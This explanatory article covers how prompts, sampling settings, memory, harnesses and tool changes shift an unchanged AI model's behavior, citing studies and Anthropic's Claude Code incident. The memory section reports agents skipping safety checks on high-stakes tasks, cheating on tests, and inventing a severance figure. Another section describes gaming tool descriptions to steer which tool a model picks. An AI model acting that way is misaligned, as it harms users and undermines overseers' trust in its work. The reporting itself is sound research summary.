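# Changes in tools, data sources and operating environment that alter an unchanged AI model's behavior

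## What stays fixed and what can change around an AI model

An AI language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and produces more text. Training sets the numbers inside it, often billions of them, which are called its *weights*. The weights stay the same until somebody trains the model further or replaces it, and a model counts as unchanged as long as its weights are the same. Its behavior can still shift, because companies usually give a model written instructions, outside programs to call and documents to consult, and they run it on server software. Any of these can change while the weights do not. An *external change* is any change outside the weights that can alter what the model does.

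External changes matter most to people who have tested a system and approved it for some use, because the test result depends on both the model's weights and everything around them at the time of the test. Chemical engineers face a similar problem when a plant starts using a new feedstock. AI laws have begun to define which changes count, but people still disagree about whether an approval should remain valid after a change that leaves the model itself unchanged.

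### What the output depends on

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token, usually with some randomness. The whole output *y* is therefore a draw from a probability distribution:

$$y \sim p(y \mid c;\, w, s)$$

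Here *w* is the weights, and *s* is the serving and sampling settings, which are the rules for picking tokens and the *serving stack* (the hardware and software that run the weights). The *context*, *c*, is all the text and data the model receives before it produces its next output. It includes system instructions, tool descriptions, external data and the conversation history, according to *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

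A model with fixed weights *w* is a fixed function, but its output still depends on its input. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain how this works in *The Token Not Taken*. The weights include one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The model computes another vector from the context and scores each token by how well the two vectors line up. The token vectors stay fixed after training, but the context vector changes with the text, so the same token can score high after one text and low after another.

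Settings act later, on the step from scores to probabilities. The best-known of them is temperature, *T*, which divides every score *z* before the conversion:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

In a toy example from Hydari and Iqbal, a support agent in a refund dispute has four possible next moves: look up the order, escalate the case, ask a question or deny the request. Their scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, respectively. At a temperature of 0.5, the agent looks up the order with probability 86.9% and denies the request with probability 0.1%. At a temperature of 2.0, those probabilities are 45.3% and 7.9%. The weights and context are the same in both cases, so the scores are too.

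Changing the temperature can have a large effect in real systems. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran the coding model DeepSWE-preview on 500 programming tasks ten times at each of two temperatures. It solved an average of 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0. Another coding model, Devstral-2, scored about the same at both of its settings (63.5% and 63.8%), but its temperature went only from 0.2 to 0, so the comparison does not show which model is more sensitive to temperature.

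Context can affect a model's behavior as much or more. Most of the context comes from the *harness*, the software that assembles it, runs the model's tools and manages its memory. Some papers call this software a scaffold. In the same experiments, Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks in one harness and 34.9% in another at the same temperature.

A change of context can be as small as one sentence on a web page. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with identical prompts, tools and step limits, once on saved copies of web pages and once on the live web. One task was to name the richest billionaire, as of April 2025, from the country that produces the world's most expensive tea. With the saved pages, the model correctly answered Zhang Yiming. On the live web, the top search result included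 an outdated Wikipedia sentence naming Zhong Shanshan, and the model gave that name. This is a single pair of runs, which could differ by chance, but chance is the weaker explanation because the wrong name appeared in the search results.

### Why a small difference grows in an agent

A chatbot's altered answer may end with that answer. An *agent* is a model that a harness runs in a loop, so that it can take actions through tools and see the results. A *tool* is an outside program or service that the model can call, such as a search engine or a payment system. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the context to the model, and the model returns either a final message or a request to use a tool. If it asks for a tool, the harness runs it, appends the request and the result to the context, and calls the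 model again. With *o* for the tool's result and ⊕ for appending, round *t* leads to round *t* + 1 like this:

$$c_{t+1} = c_t \oplus y_t \oplus o_t$$

The context in each round includes the full context from the previous round, until the conversation grows too long and the harness replaces the history with a shorter version. If the model's output changes in round 2, the changed output is part of the input in rounds 3, 4 and 5. The change may also lead to a different tool call, whose result becomes part of the input too.

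Bjarnason and colleagues show that a very small difference can change whether an agent succeeds. They ran Qwen3-32B twice on the same repair to Django, a widely used web framework, with temperature 0 both times. The two runs matched for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched only a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, which broke the code. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the task. No one had deliberately changed anything between the runs, and the likely cause is tiny numerical variation in the serving stack. An altered document or tool result can affect an agent's later steps in the same way. Because runs can also diverge without any deliberate change, a single run that differs from yesterday's is poor evidence that something around the model has changed.

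### An invented example: the refund agent

In this invented example, an online shop uses an agent to handle refund requests. The shop rents the model from a provider over the internet, and the weights stay fixed throughout. The agent has an order-lookup tool that reads the shop's database and a refund tool that sends money through an outside payment company, and it can search the web. It also uses *retrieval*, in which the harness fetches documents from a collection or the web and places them in the model's context. The collection, called a *corpus*, holds the shop's policy documents, which include a rule that customers may return goods within 30 days.

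Suppose the shop's database team switches the delivery dates in the lookup results from day-month to month-day order, while the weights, instructions and policy stay the same. The agent now reads a customer's 3 April delivery as 4 March, concludes that the 30 days are over, and refuses the refund. When the customer objects, the agent may well defend its refusal, because its context now contains both the refusal and the misread date.

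### Who makes the change and who hears of it

The team that runs the shop's agent could learn of some external changes in advance and of others only from their effects. The table sorts the changes in this invented example by who makes them and whether the team hears of them.

| Who makes the change | The team hears of it | The team does not hear of it |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The provider emails its customers about a new default temperature | The provider adjusts the filter that screens messages to the model |
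| Deploying company | The team rewrites the agent's instructions | The legal department uploads a new returns policy to the corpus |
| Third party | The payment company announces a new version of its refund service | The payment company rewords the description of the refund tool |
| Nobody in particular | A postal strike delays parcels, and the news reports it | Customers start sending long messages drafted by their own AI assistants |

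Providers themselves distinguish a model's weights from the systems around them. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that each current Claude model has an identifier for one fixed set of weights, but that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around those weights can change over time. These changes occasionally produce "minor differences in observable behavior", a description Anthropic gives without measurements. It tells customers who notice an unexpected difference under the same identifier that an infrastructure update is the most likely cause. Those customers have learned of the change from the model's behavior. Companies that host other developers' models often disclose even less. They choose temperatures, penalties on repeated words and default system prompts, usually without documenting them, according to *API-TAIL* (2026), a TokenRhythm Technologies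 study of how to audit such hosts.

The deploying company often makes the most changes, because editing a harness is cheaper and quicker than retraining a model. *Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (2026) describes how the TaoLive team does this for its AI hosts of live shopping broadcasts. Its operations staff add instruction modules every week and revise prompts when they see bad answers. In one test, the team edited only the harness, and the accuracy of the replies rose from 82.40 to 92.13 on the team's scale. A second round of edits brought a small further improvement, but the third and fourth made accuracy, effectiveness or both worse.

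A better harness can lower a model's performance at first. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers moved a trained model to a new harness whose added actions made higher scores possible. With its weights frozen, the model succeeded less often than before.

Third parties change tools for their own reasons. The TaoLive team has to update its tool interfaces when the services behind them change. Many agents also reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to models, and Bolin notes that an MCP server can change its list of tools during a conversation. The server can notify the harness of the change, but a person may never see the notification. Acting on it in the middle of a long conversation also costs money, because the provider can no longer reuse computation from earlier rounds.

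The last row of the table covers changes that nobody makes deliberately and so nobody announces, such as dates passing, stock running out, and customers' habits shifting. The deployer cannot remove this variation by controlling the settings. Fixing the random seed makes the token draws repeatable under matched conditions, but, as Hydari and Iqbal point out, it does not stop a web page or a database row from changing.

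### How this differs from a swap of the model

A provider can also replace the weights while keeping the model's name. The output then comes from *p*(*y* | *c*; *w*′, *s*), so the model itself has changed. Providers announce some of these swaps. Google, for example, offers a "latest" name for variants of its Gemini models, moves it to each new release, and gives customers two weeks' notice by email. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) defines *model substitution* as a secret swap, in which a provider serves a different model from the one it advertises and bills for, perhaps to save money.

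A covert swap changes *w*, so it is not an external change. But the customer sees only *y*, which makes the two hard to tell apart. TokenRhythm's audit sent 200 requests, the way an ordinary user would, to detect whether a host was answering a tenth of all requests with an older model. It caught the substitution 69% of the time when the older model's answers came from one independent host, but never when they came from its developer's platform. The older model was the same release in both cases, so the way a host serves a model can determine whether an audit detects a change of weights.

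The reverse case is to change the model and keep its surroundings fixed. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) sets out a framework for replacing an agent's model while its externally stored persona and memory stay identical, and then measuring how far the agent's behavior drifts.

### What an approval covers

*Assurance* is the evidence and review that justify confidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the refund agent, it might consist of a thousand test conversations, a security review of the refund tool and a manager's signature. The stated use matters because evidence that the agent handles refunds well does not show that it can give legal advice.

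The *assured system* is the set of components and conditions that an assurance claim covers. People often name only the model, as when a company reports that it has approved a certain version of Claude or Gemini. The essay *Version Drift* argues that evaluators test a configuration: the exact model release plus its instructions, settings, tools, retrieval sources and filters. The results above support this description of what a test measures, but they do not settle how much an approval should cover. A regulator could approve less than the evaluator tested and put conditions on the rest.

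A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a defined setting. It starts from a claim, breaks it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. The shop's top claim might be that the agent almost never pays a refund the policy forbids. A smaller claim would be that the agent reads delivery dates correctly, supported by tests run with the old date format. After the database team's change, those tests no longer support that claim, but the evidence for the other smaller claims still holds.

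The *operating envelope* is the stated range of inputs and conditions within which the assurance evidence is meant to hold. The shop might limit its envelope to messages in English, refunds of up to 100 euros, and named versions of the lookup and refund tools. The TaoLive team uses a related idea in training, preparing its model for harness changes drawn from a "specified change envelope" instead of for one fixed harness. Some conditions, such as a tool's version number or the size of a refund, are easy to specify and check. Web search is harder because the shop can restrict the agent to approved sites but cannot list in advance what those sites will contain.

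## Prompts, settings and memory in the software around the model

In March and April 2026, Anthropic changed a setting, the handling of conversation history and an instruction in the harness of Claude Code, its coding agent. The changes made the agent perform worse, and many users concluded that the Claude models themselves had declined. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, traced the complaints to the harness and found no fault in the API through which other developers reach the same models. Experiments on other agents show that such changes can have much larger effects, and that the same change can help one model and harm another.

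### Three changes to Claude Code

| Change | Introduced | Reversed | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort goes from high to medium | March 4 | April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| A bug discards earlier reasoning on every turn | March 26 | April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| The system prompt limits the length of answers | April 16 | April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

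*Reasoning effort* is a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it answers or acts. Claude Code had run Opus 4.6 at high effort since February, and some users found that the model occasionally thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results on most tasks with much shorter waits. Anthropic judged the loss of quality to be worth the time saved, so it made medium the default and explained why in a message inside the product. Users disagreed, but most of them stayed on the default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to find, so the company reversed its decision. The default is now extra-high effort for Opus 4.7 and high effort for the other models.

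The March 26 change contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation history, which gives the model access to its reasons for earlier edits and tool calls. The cache that lets Anthropic reuse computation from earlier turns expires when the user is inactive, so after an hour's break Anthropic has to process the whole history again. The new code was supposed to delete old reasoning once after such a break, so that the session would resume faster. Instead it deleted old reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, the code deleted even the reasoning from the current turn.

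The agent kept working with less and less record of the reasons for its actions. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The deletions also repeatedly invalidated the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits unusually fast.

This bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and the staff's own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce, and one, a change in how the product displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. Idle sessions are ordinary for some users, although Anthropic describes them as a corner case. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, had 11 of them open when he read Anthropic's account, and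 estimated that he spends more time in such sessions than in new ones.

The April 16 change was to the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a harness places ahead of the user's messages. Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, which helps on hard problems but uses more tokens. Before its release, Anthropic added a line telling the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal tests showed no decline. After the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests while removing individual lines from the prompt, a method called ablation. One of those tests showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company removed the line immediately. One test is weak evidence of the size of the harm, and Anthropic says the line caused harm in combination with other prompt changes. The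 line also applied to two older models that did not tend to write at length.

Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. Anthropic started investigating in early March but could not at first tell users' reports from the usual variation in feedback. InfoQ (2026) describes an outside audit in which Stella Laurenzo analyzed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that the agent had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's account describes similar symptoms but does not confirm every claim in the audit.

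Anthropic then adopted several controls:

- More of its staff will use the exact public version of Claude Code.
- Every change to the system prompt will go through a broad set of tests on each model, with ablations of individual lines.
- Changes meant for one model will apply only to that model.
- Any change that might make the agent less capable will go through a trial period, a broader set of tests and a gradual release.
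- New tools will make prompt changes easier to review and audit, and the company's automated code reviewer will see more of the related code.

The broader tests would probably have caught the length limit, since a broader test exposed it. They are less certain to catch another bug like the one in March, which stayed hidden even when staff tested public versions. The code reviewer may help more. When Anthropic gave it the faulty change with all the related code, it found the bug when running on Opus 4.7 but not on Opus 4.6.

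### Effort settings change how an agent works

The effort setting affects an agent's strategy as well as its speed. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models at several effort levels while keeping the tasks, prompts and harness the same. One benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, tests agents on repairing real software, and its original test environment contained the correct fixes in each project's history. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol looked up the fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. Much of the apparent improvement in programming at high effort therefore came from looking up the answer more often.

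In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), a high effort setting raised the scores of five models by 2.7 to 5.7 points but lowered the score of a sixth, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by 3.7. Kimi's pass rate fell especially sharply on 28 tasks that tested its initiative, from 52% to 27%. It wrote more at high effort but made fewer tool calls, 54 per run instead of 89.

Effort can also affect safety. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) describes tests in which a harmful request was scattered through a long text, so the model had to piece it together. The paper's safety score rose from 27.0% at low effort to 64.6% at medium and 80.4% at high. At low effort, the model usually assembled the request correctly but failed to identify it as harmful. A company that lowers effort to shorten waiting times may therefore make its agent easier to misuse.

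### The size of a prompt change says little about its effect

One line added to the system prompt in April made Claude Code perform worse. A few months later, Anthropic removed over 80% of the prompt for its newer models, according to its article *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*. Vonk (2026), in *Delete your CLAUDE.md every six months*, reports that Boris Cherny, who built Claude Code, said in a talk that nothing broke. The model changed at the same time, so this does not show the effect of the prompt alone. Upsun's *Prompts are the new legacy code* describes a closer test, in which the company cut about 80% of the system prompt of its code-review agent, removed four sub-agents, and compared the versions on the same model, Claude Opus 5. Upsun reports that quality stayed the same, reviews were 25% faster, and each review cost less than half as much.

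Some prompt changes affect how much text an agent reads far more than how many tasks it solves. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) reports that when researchers discouraged coding agents from writing their own tests, one model solved 1.8 percentage points fewer tasks and read a third less text, while another solved 2.6 points fewer and read half as much. Each agent attempted each task only once per prompt, so the small differences in success could be due to chance.

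Other changes affect how a model acts on information it already has. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on reports of bugs that had already been fixed, where the right response was to leave the code alone. The model did this 80.5% of the time with a prompt that presented doing nothing as an option, and 65.5% of the time with a prompt about reproducing the bug. It identified the bug as already fixed at similar rates with both prompts (81.0% and 79.5%).

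Instructions can also interfere with one another, as Anthropic found with its length limit. *Instruction Bleed* (2026) proposes a test for this in systems that assemble a prompt from separate modules. The tester measures the behavior that one module governs, adds another module, and measures it again. None of the systems the paper examines had such a test.

### Memory can carry an instruction too far

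The March bug made Claude Code perform worse by deleting part of its history, but keeping more history can also cause harm. Many harnesses now give an agent memory that lasts across sessions, often as notes the agent writes for itself. These notes later enter its context, so its behavior can change even if the company running it has changed nothing.

Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, had agents do minor coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking, and the agent wrote a note about this. The researchers then loaded the note into new sessions with simulated high-stakes tasks, such as changing a payment, where the agent should have asked the user or run a safety check. Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted unsafely less than 1% of the time. With notes, Sonnet 4.6 did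 so in 66–81% of cases and Opus 4.7 in 35–58%, depending on the type of task.

Part of the problem is how agents write notes. Sonnet 4.6 wrote in one note that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions", without mentioning the minor chore that prompted the request. Liang and colleagues rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than the user's instruction. But the agents' rate of unsafe actions still rose to between 10% and 60% when they received the original transcript instead of a note. The researchers designed the scenarios to expose this failure, so the rates do not estimate how often it happens in ordinary use.

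The effect varies by model and by task. In another experiment, agents first legitimately updated outdated software tests, then faced tasks they could pass only by cheating. Notes from the earlier work raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%, but raised the stronger Fable 5's only from 18% to 19%. Fable 5 was affected more by notes about users who had suffered from uncritical feedback. After reading them, it claimed to find flaws in 53.9% of sound arguments, compared with at most 4% without the notes.

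Memory can also become riskier as it grows, but this is hard to measure because an agent's work changes over time too. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of an email agent on 1,867 messages from one Enron mailbox, which grew more sensitive as the company approached collapse. Violations accumulated both with and without memory. To separate the effect of memory from that of the changing work, the researchers saved copies of an agent's memory at different stages and tested the agent with each copy on the same requests. They counted a violation only if the agent behaved safely without memory and they could trace the unsafe content to its memory. The rate of these violations still tended to rise as memory grew.

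In one example, a memory system read two authorized emails about severance payments of £15,000 and £25,000 and summarized the amounts as a range. When another employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000, which neither email supported.

### What happened when one study changed only the harness

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured how much a harness's design changes a model's scores on safety benchmarks. The study gave six models largely the same questions, both directly and through three harnesses, and scored 60,112 responses. Its four benchmarks covered social bias, common misconceptions, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's stated opinions) and whether a model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones.

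The harnesses worked as follows:

- **ReAct:** the model reasons and calls simple tools, such as a calculator, for up to five rounds.
- **Multi-agent:** a second copy of the model criticizes the first answer, and the first copy can revise it once.
- **Map-reduce:** the model splits the question into smaller ones, separate calls to the same model answer them, and a final call combines the answers.

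The models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time when asked directly. The rate was 75.1% with ReAct and 75.0% with the multi-agent harness, both within the two-point margin Gringras had set in advance for treating results as equivalent. With map-reduce, it fell 7.3 points to 68.6%.

Three of the benchmarks are multiple choice, and under map-reduce the model usually left the answer options out of the smaller questions it wrote. Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs, 75 of which had answer options in the original question. The options appeared in none of the 150 calls that answered the first smaller question, 3 of the 148 that answered the second, and 5 of the 125 that answered the third. The final call included the options, but the model had to choose among them using answers it had usually written without them.

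Gringras therefore attributes part of the drop to a change in what the benchmark measured. In a separate experiment on matched questions, models resisted sycophancy 33.7% of the time when the questions were multiple-choice and 53.3% when they were open-ended. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and an AI judge scored the open-ended ones, so this gap partly reflects the scoring. The experiment alone does not explain the drop, because open-ended answers scored higher on bias and misconceptions, while map-reduce scored lower on both.

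A more direct test supports Gringras's reading better. The study gave the answer options back to every call on 200 questions about bias and misconceptions, and calculated how much of the loss each model recovered:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{safe with options restored} - \text{safe with map-reduce}}{\text{safe when asked directly} - \text{safe with map-reduce}}$$

Opus 4.6 recovered (186 − 157) / (189 − 157), or 91%, of the loss. DeepSeek V3.2 recovered 66%, Mistral Large 2 63%, GPT-5.2 40% and Llama 4 nothing. Missing options therefore explain much of the loss for some models but not all. The restored prompts also included an instruction to consider the options, which may have helped too. Such a harness harms a company that uses it even if the model's values are the same, because the company's customers receive the worse answers.

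Gringras also varied the instructions inside a harness while keeping the number of calls the same. An instruction to check aggressively for bias lowered all six models' accuracy on the bias benchmark, by 2.3 points for Opus 4.6 and 22.0 for Mistral Large 2. The models became too cautious. Among questions that the passage did answer, the share they said could not be determined rose from 9.4% to 31.6%. A similar instruction to check for misconceptions raised every model's score on the misconceptions benchmark, by up to 18.7 points.

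### Why averages hide the changes that matter

The most harmful changes either removed information that the model needed or applied an instruction where it did not belong. The March bug and map-reduce did the former. The length limit, the aggressive bias check and the overbroad notes did the latter. Harnesses that kept the whole question intact had little effect on average, and so did removing instructions that the model no longer needed. But a small average can conceal large effects in opposite directions, as the sycophancy results from Gringras show:

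| Model | Resists sycophancy, asked directly | With map-reduce | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 |

One possible reason is that some models copied the user's political leanings, values or opinions into the smaller questions. Opus 4.6 did this on about half of the items and Llama 4 on about a quarter. Opus resisted sycophancy only 18.7% of the time when it copied these details, compared with 46.0% when it didn't. Gringras looked for this pattern after seeing the results, so the explanation is tentative.

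Averaging over questions hides effects in the same way. The multi-agent harness lowered the overall safety score by less than a point. But it cut accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on bias questions where the passage contained the answer, and raised it from 83.5% to 87.6% on questions about misconceptions.

Gringras also calculated that the choice of harness explains 0.5% of the variation in the results and the choice of benchmark 15.1%. The first figure sounds negligible, but it is what a 7.3-point drop in one of four conditions looks like on this scale. Each answer is either safe or unsafe, so with an average safety rate *p̄* of about 0.74, the total variance is *p̄*(1 − *p̄*). A rough calculation from the four overall rates gives nearly the same share:

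$$\frac{\text{variance between the four rates}}{\bar p(1-\bar p)} \approx \frac{0.00086}{0.194} \approx 0.4\%$$

Most of the variation is between individual answers. The benchmark's share is large mainly because some benchmarks are much harder than others. Models asked directly scored 90.8% on the bias benchmark and 33.8% on the sycophancy benchmark. Neither share predicts how a company's own model will perform on its own task. For DeepSeek V3.2 on the misconceptions benchmark, for example, scores under the best and worst harnesses were 47.5 points apart.

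Huyut (2026) found a similar pattern in *The Harness Is the Model*, a smaller study of realistic work. The study ran four models in five harnesses at a simulated bank and checked whether they followed rules based on EU law. Averaged over the models, the best and worst harnesses differed by 4.8 points. The difference was 11.5 points for qwen3.8-flash-next and 1.9 for deepseek-v4.1-flash, but the evidence that the choice of harness affects models differently was suggestive but not conclusive (*p* = 0.07). Adding a long, harmless customer history raised rule violations from 9.6% to 11.1%, and having a second copy of the model review each action lowered them to 6.4%. No harness fixed the most common errors, which came from miscounting days.

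In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026), three harnesses running the same two models differed by at most 8 percentage points in the share of tasks they solved, but by a factor of 40 in the tokens they used per solved task. A company that tracked only success rates could therefore miss a large increase in costs after switching harnesses.

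## Tools whose descriptions, outputs or permissions change

A company controls its own harness, but other organizations own many of the tools its agent calls. A tool's owner can reword its description, change the format of its inputs or results, make the same request do something different, or add new tools and permissions. When a format changes, old calls usually fail, so agents and automatic checks notice the problem. They have much more trouble detecting when a call still succeeds but does something different.

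### How a model uses a tool

The model never sees a tool's code. In the first version of the Model Context Protocol (2024), the harness asks a server for its tools, and the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language and an input format for each one. The harness places this text in the model's context. For the refund tool, it might read:

- Name: `issue_refund`
- Description: Refunds a customer for an order.
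- Inputs: `order_id` (text), `amount` (whole number)

The model uses this text to choose a tool, then writes a call with the tool's name and a value for each input. The harness passes the call to the server and the result back to the model. Kim and Kang (2026) point out in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* that an ordinary call contains only the name and the values, so it does not identify which version of the tool the model read about.

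Editing a tool's description or altering its results changes the model's context and may change what the model does. A change to the server's code can change what a tool call does even if the context and the call stay the same.

### How researchers test changing tools

Early researchers treated changes in tools as a nuisance. *LiveMCPBench* (2025) reports that ToolBench, a benchmark built on real online services, lost many of its tools because their interfaces kept changing. *StableToolBench* (2024) replaced the live services with a virtual server that stored past responses and simulated missing ones. This made scores comparable over time but removed the changes that a working agent has to handle.

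In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) traced 515 MCP servers through 9,273 published versions and found that developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1%. Many old versions no longer run, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 edit the code of 123 servers over five rounds, with instructions to keep the original functions working. Twelve models then attempted 201 tasks, and an AI judge scored their attempts from 1 to 10.

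| Model | Original tools | After five rounds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.77 | −5.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.16 | +2.2% |

These drops probably overstate the harm, because the researchers wrote the tasks for the original tools and kept only tasks that those tools could solve. They also tested agents on real old versions of 50 servers, where GPT-5.4 scored 6.63, compared with 7.56 on the current versions. The older tools gave the worse results here, although Liu and colleagues present this as confirmation. Together the tests show that an agent's performance depends on which version of the tools it gets, but not that updates usually make agents worse.

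### Edited descriptions

Editing a tool's description can change whether a model chooses it over another tool that does the same thing. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* with 258 requests that each needed one tool. They gave the model two identical copies of the tool, edited the description of one, and ran every request with the copies in both orders. In one test, they added a sentence that called the tool the best one for the job and urged the model to use it at every opportunity. GPT-4.1 then used the edited copy correctly in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 66.9% and 8.5%.

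Combining several edits, including a usage example and a claim that OpenAI trusted the tool, raised the ratio to about 12 to 1 for GPT-4.1. A more professional tone or an added translation barely changed which tool GPT-4.1 or Qwen chose. References to famous companies influenced GPT-4.1 but not Qwen.

A test that measures only success would miss this shift, because GPT-4.1 used at least one copy correctly about as often with the added sentence (78.9% of cases) as with identical descriptions (81.0%). But the deploying company may care a great deal which tool the agent uses, since two real tools that do the same job may belong to different companies, with different prices and privacy terms.

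The order in which tools are listed also affects which one a model uses. When two copies of a tool had identical descriptions, GPT-4.1 used the first correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. The current draft of the Model Context Protocol recommends that servers always list their tools in the same order, partly so that harnesses can reuse earlier computation. Doing so would also remove one accidental cause of changed behavior.

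Description edits have much less effect when the model has no other tool to choose. Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, added marketing language and outdated examples to tool descriptions in 300 tasks, each of which offered one tool and needed one call. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy fell only from 0.760 to 0.747.

In longer tasks, a helpful addition to a tool's description can make an agent perform worse even without a rival tool. One task from Liu and colleagues was to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. The ticket tool accepted either place names or station codes, and the agent originally searched for all trains between the two cities. After the description was edited to mention that another tool could look up the codes, the agent looked them up, searched only between two stations, and missed the other trains. Its score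 fell from a perfect mark to 5.

### Changed input and output formats

Owners often change formats to simplify their tools. In October 2025, GitHub (2025) merged several tools for reviewing code changes into one, with a new `method` input that selects the operation. An agent that still uses an old tool name will normally get an error.

Agents usually notice explicit tool errors. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran six models on 24 tasks with at most one fault per run: a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed input or a wrong value in a result. When the tool returned an explicit error, the agents treated it as a problem in 91.3% of runs. They could generally work around a renamed input, but a missing tool did more damage. Runs with a missing tool reached the fault-free result only 39.9% of the time, while two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state 63.3% of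 the time.

A harness can also check a call before sending it. Chattopadhyay and colleagues built a program that compares each call with the current input format. If the call is invalid, the program returns the specific errors to the model and asks for a corrected call. They tested it on 200 tasks after rewording descriptions, renaming or reordering inputs, and adding similar tools. The program raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 0.580 to 0.805. In a comparable run, simply asking the model again gave an accuracy of only 0.610.

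The repair step increased token use by 47% and also fixed some mistakes the model had made before the changes. It worked poorly with Llama 4 Scout, which often left out the tool's name. GPT-4o-mini hardly needed it, because the changes lowered its accuracy only from 0.865 to 0.840. The program caught all 45 errors the changes introduced for Qwen, but Chattopadhyay and colleagues deliberately tested only changes that kept each tool's meaning the same.

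Models have more trouble with changed units, even when the tool's description mentions them. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a training method that teaches models to pay attention to a tool's current format. In tests that included changes such as Celsius to Fahrenheit, the training reduced wrong tool choices by 14 to 16 percentage points and violations of the input format by about 9, but wrong values by less than 1.

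A change in a tool's results may not cause an error. A conventional program often crashes when a field disappears or moves, but a model reads the result as text and interprets whatever it finds. This helps when a field has been renamed, but the model may misread a delivery date if the shop's database switches the day and month.

### The same format with a new meaning

Suppose the online shop sells in dollars and its refund service expects amounts in cents. When a customer returns a $25 item, the agent sends 2500. The payment company then switches the service to whole dollars but keeps the input's name and type. For the next $25 return, the agent again sends 2500, which now requests a refund of $2,500.

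| | Before the switch | After the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Value the agent sends | 2500 | 2500 |
| Format check: is it a whole number? | Passes | Passes |
| Shop's limit: is it at most 10,000? | Passes (limit is $100) | Passes (limit is now $10,000) |
| Amount the customer receives | $25 | $2,500 |

For a value *v*, the service used to pay *v* cents and now pays *v* dollars. Both checks depend only on *v*, which has not changed, so they must give the same result as before. The switch has also raised the shop's safety limit a hundredfold in dollars, without anyone editing it.

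The payment company could update the description to say "amount in dollars". That would help only if the harness fetches the new text, the model follows it, and the context contains no other instruction to convert to cents. A safer design puts the unit in the input's name. If the service replaced `amount_cents` with `amount_dollars`, the old call would fail the format check, so no money would move.

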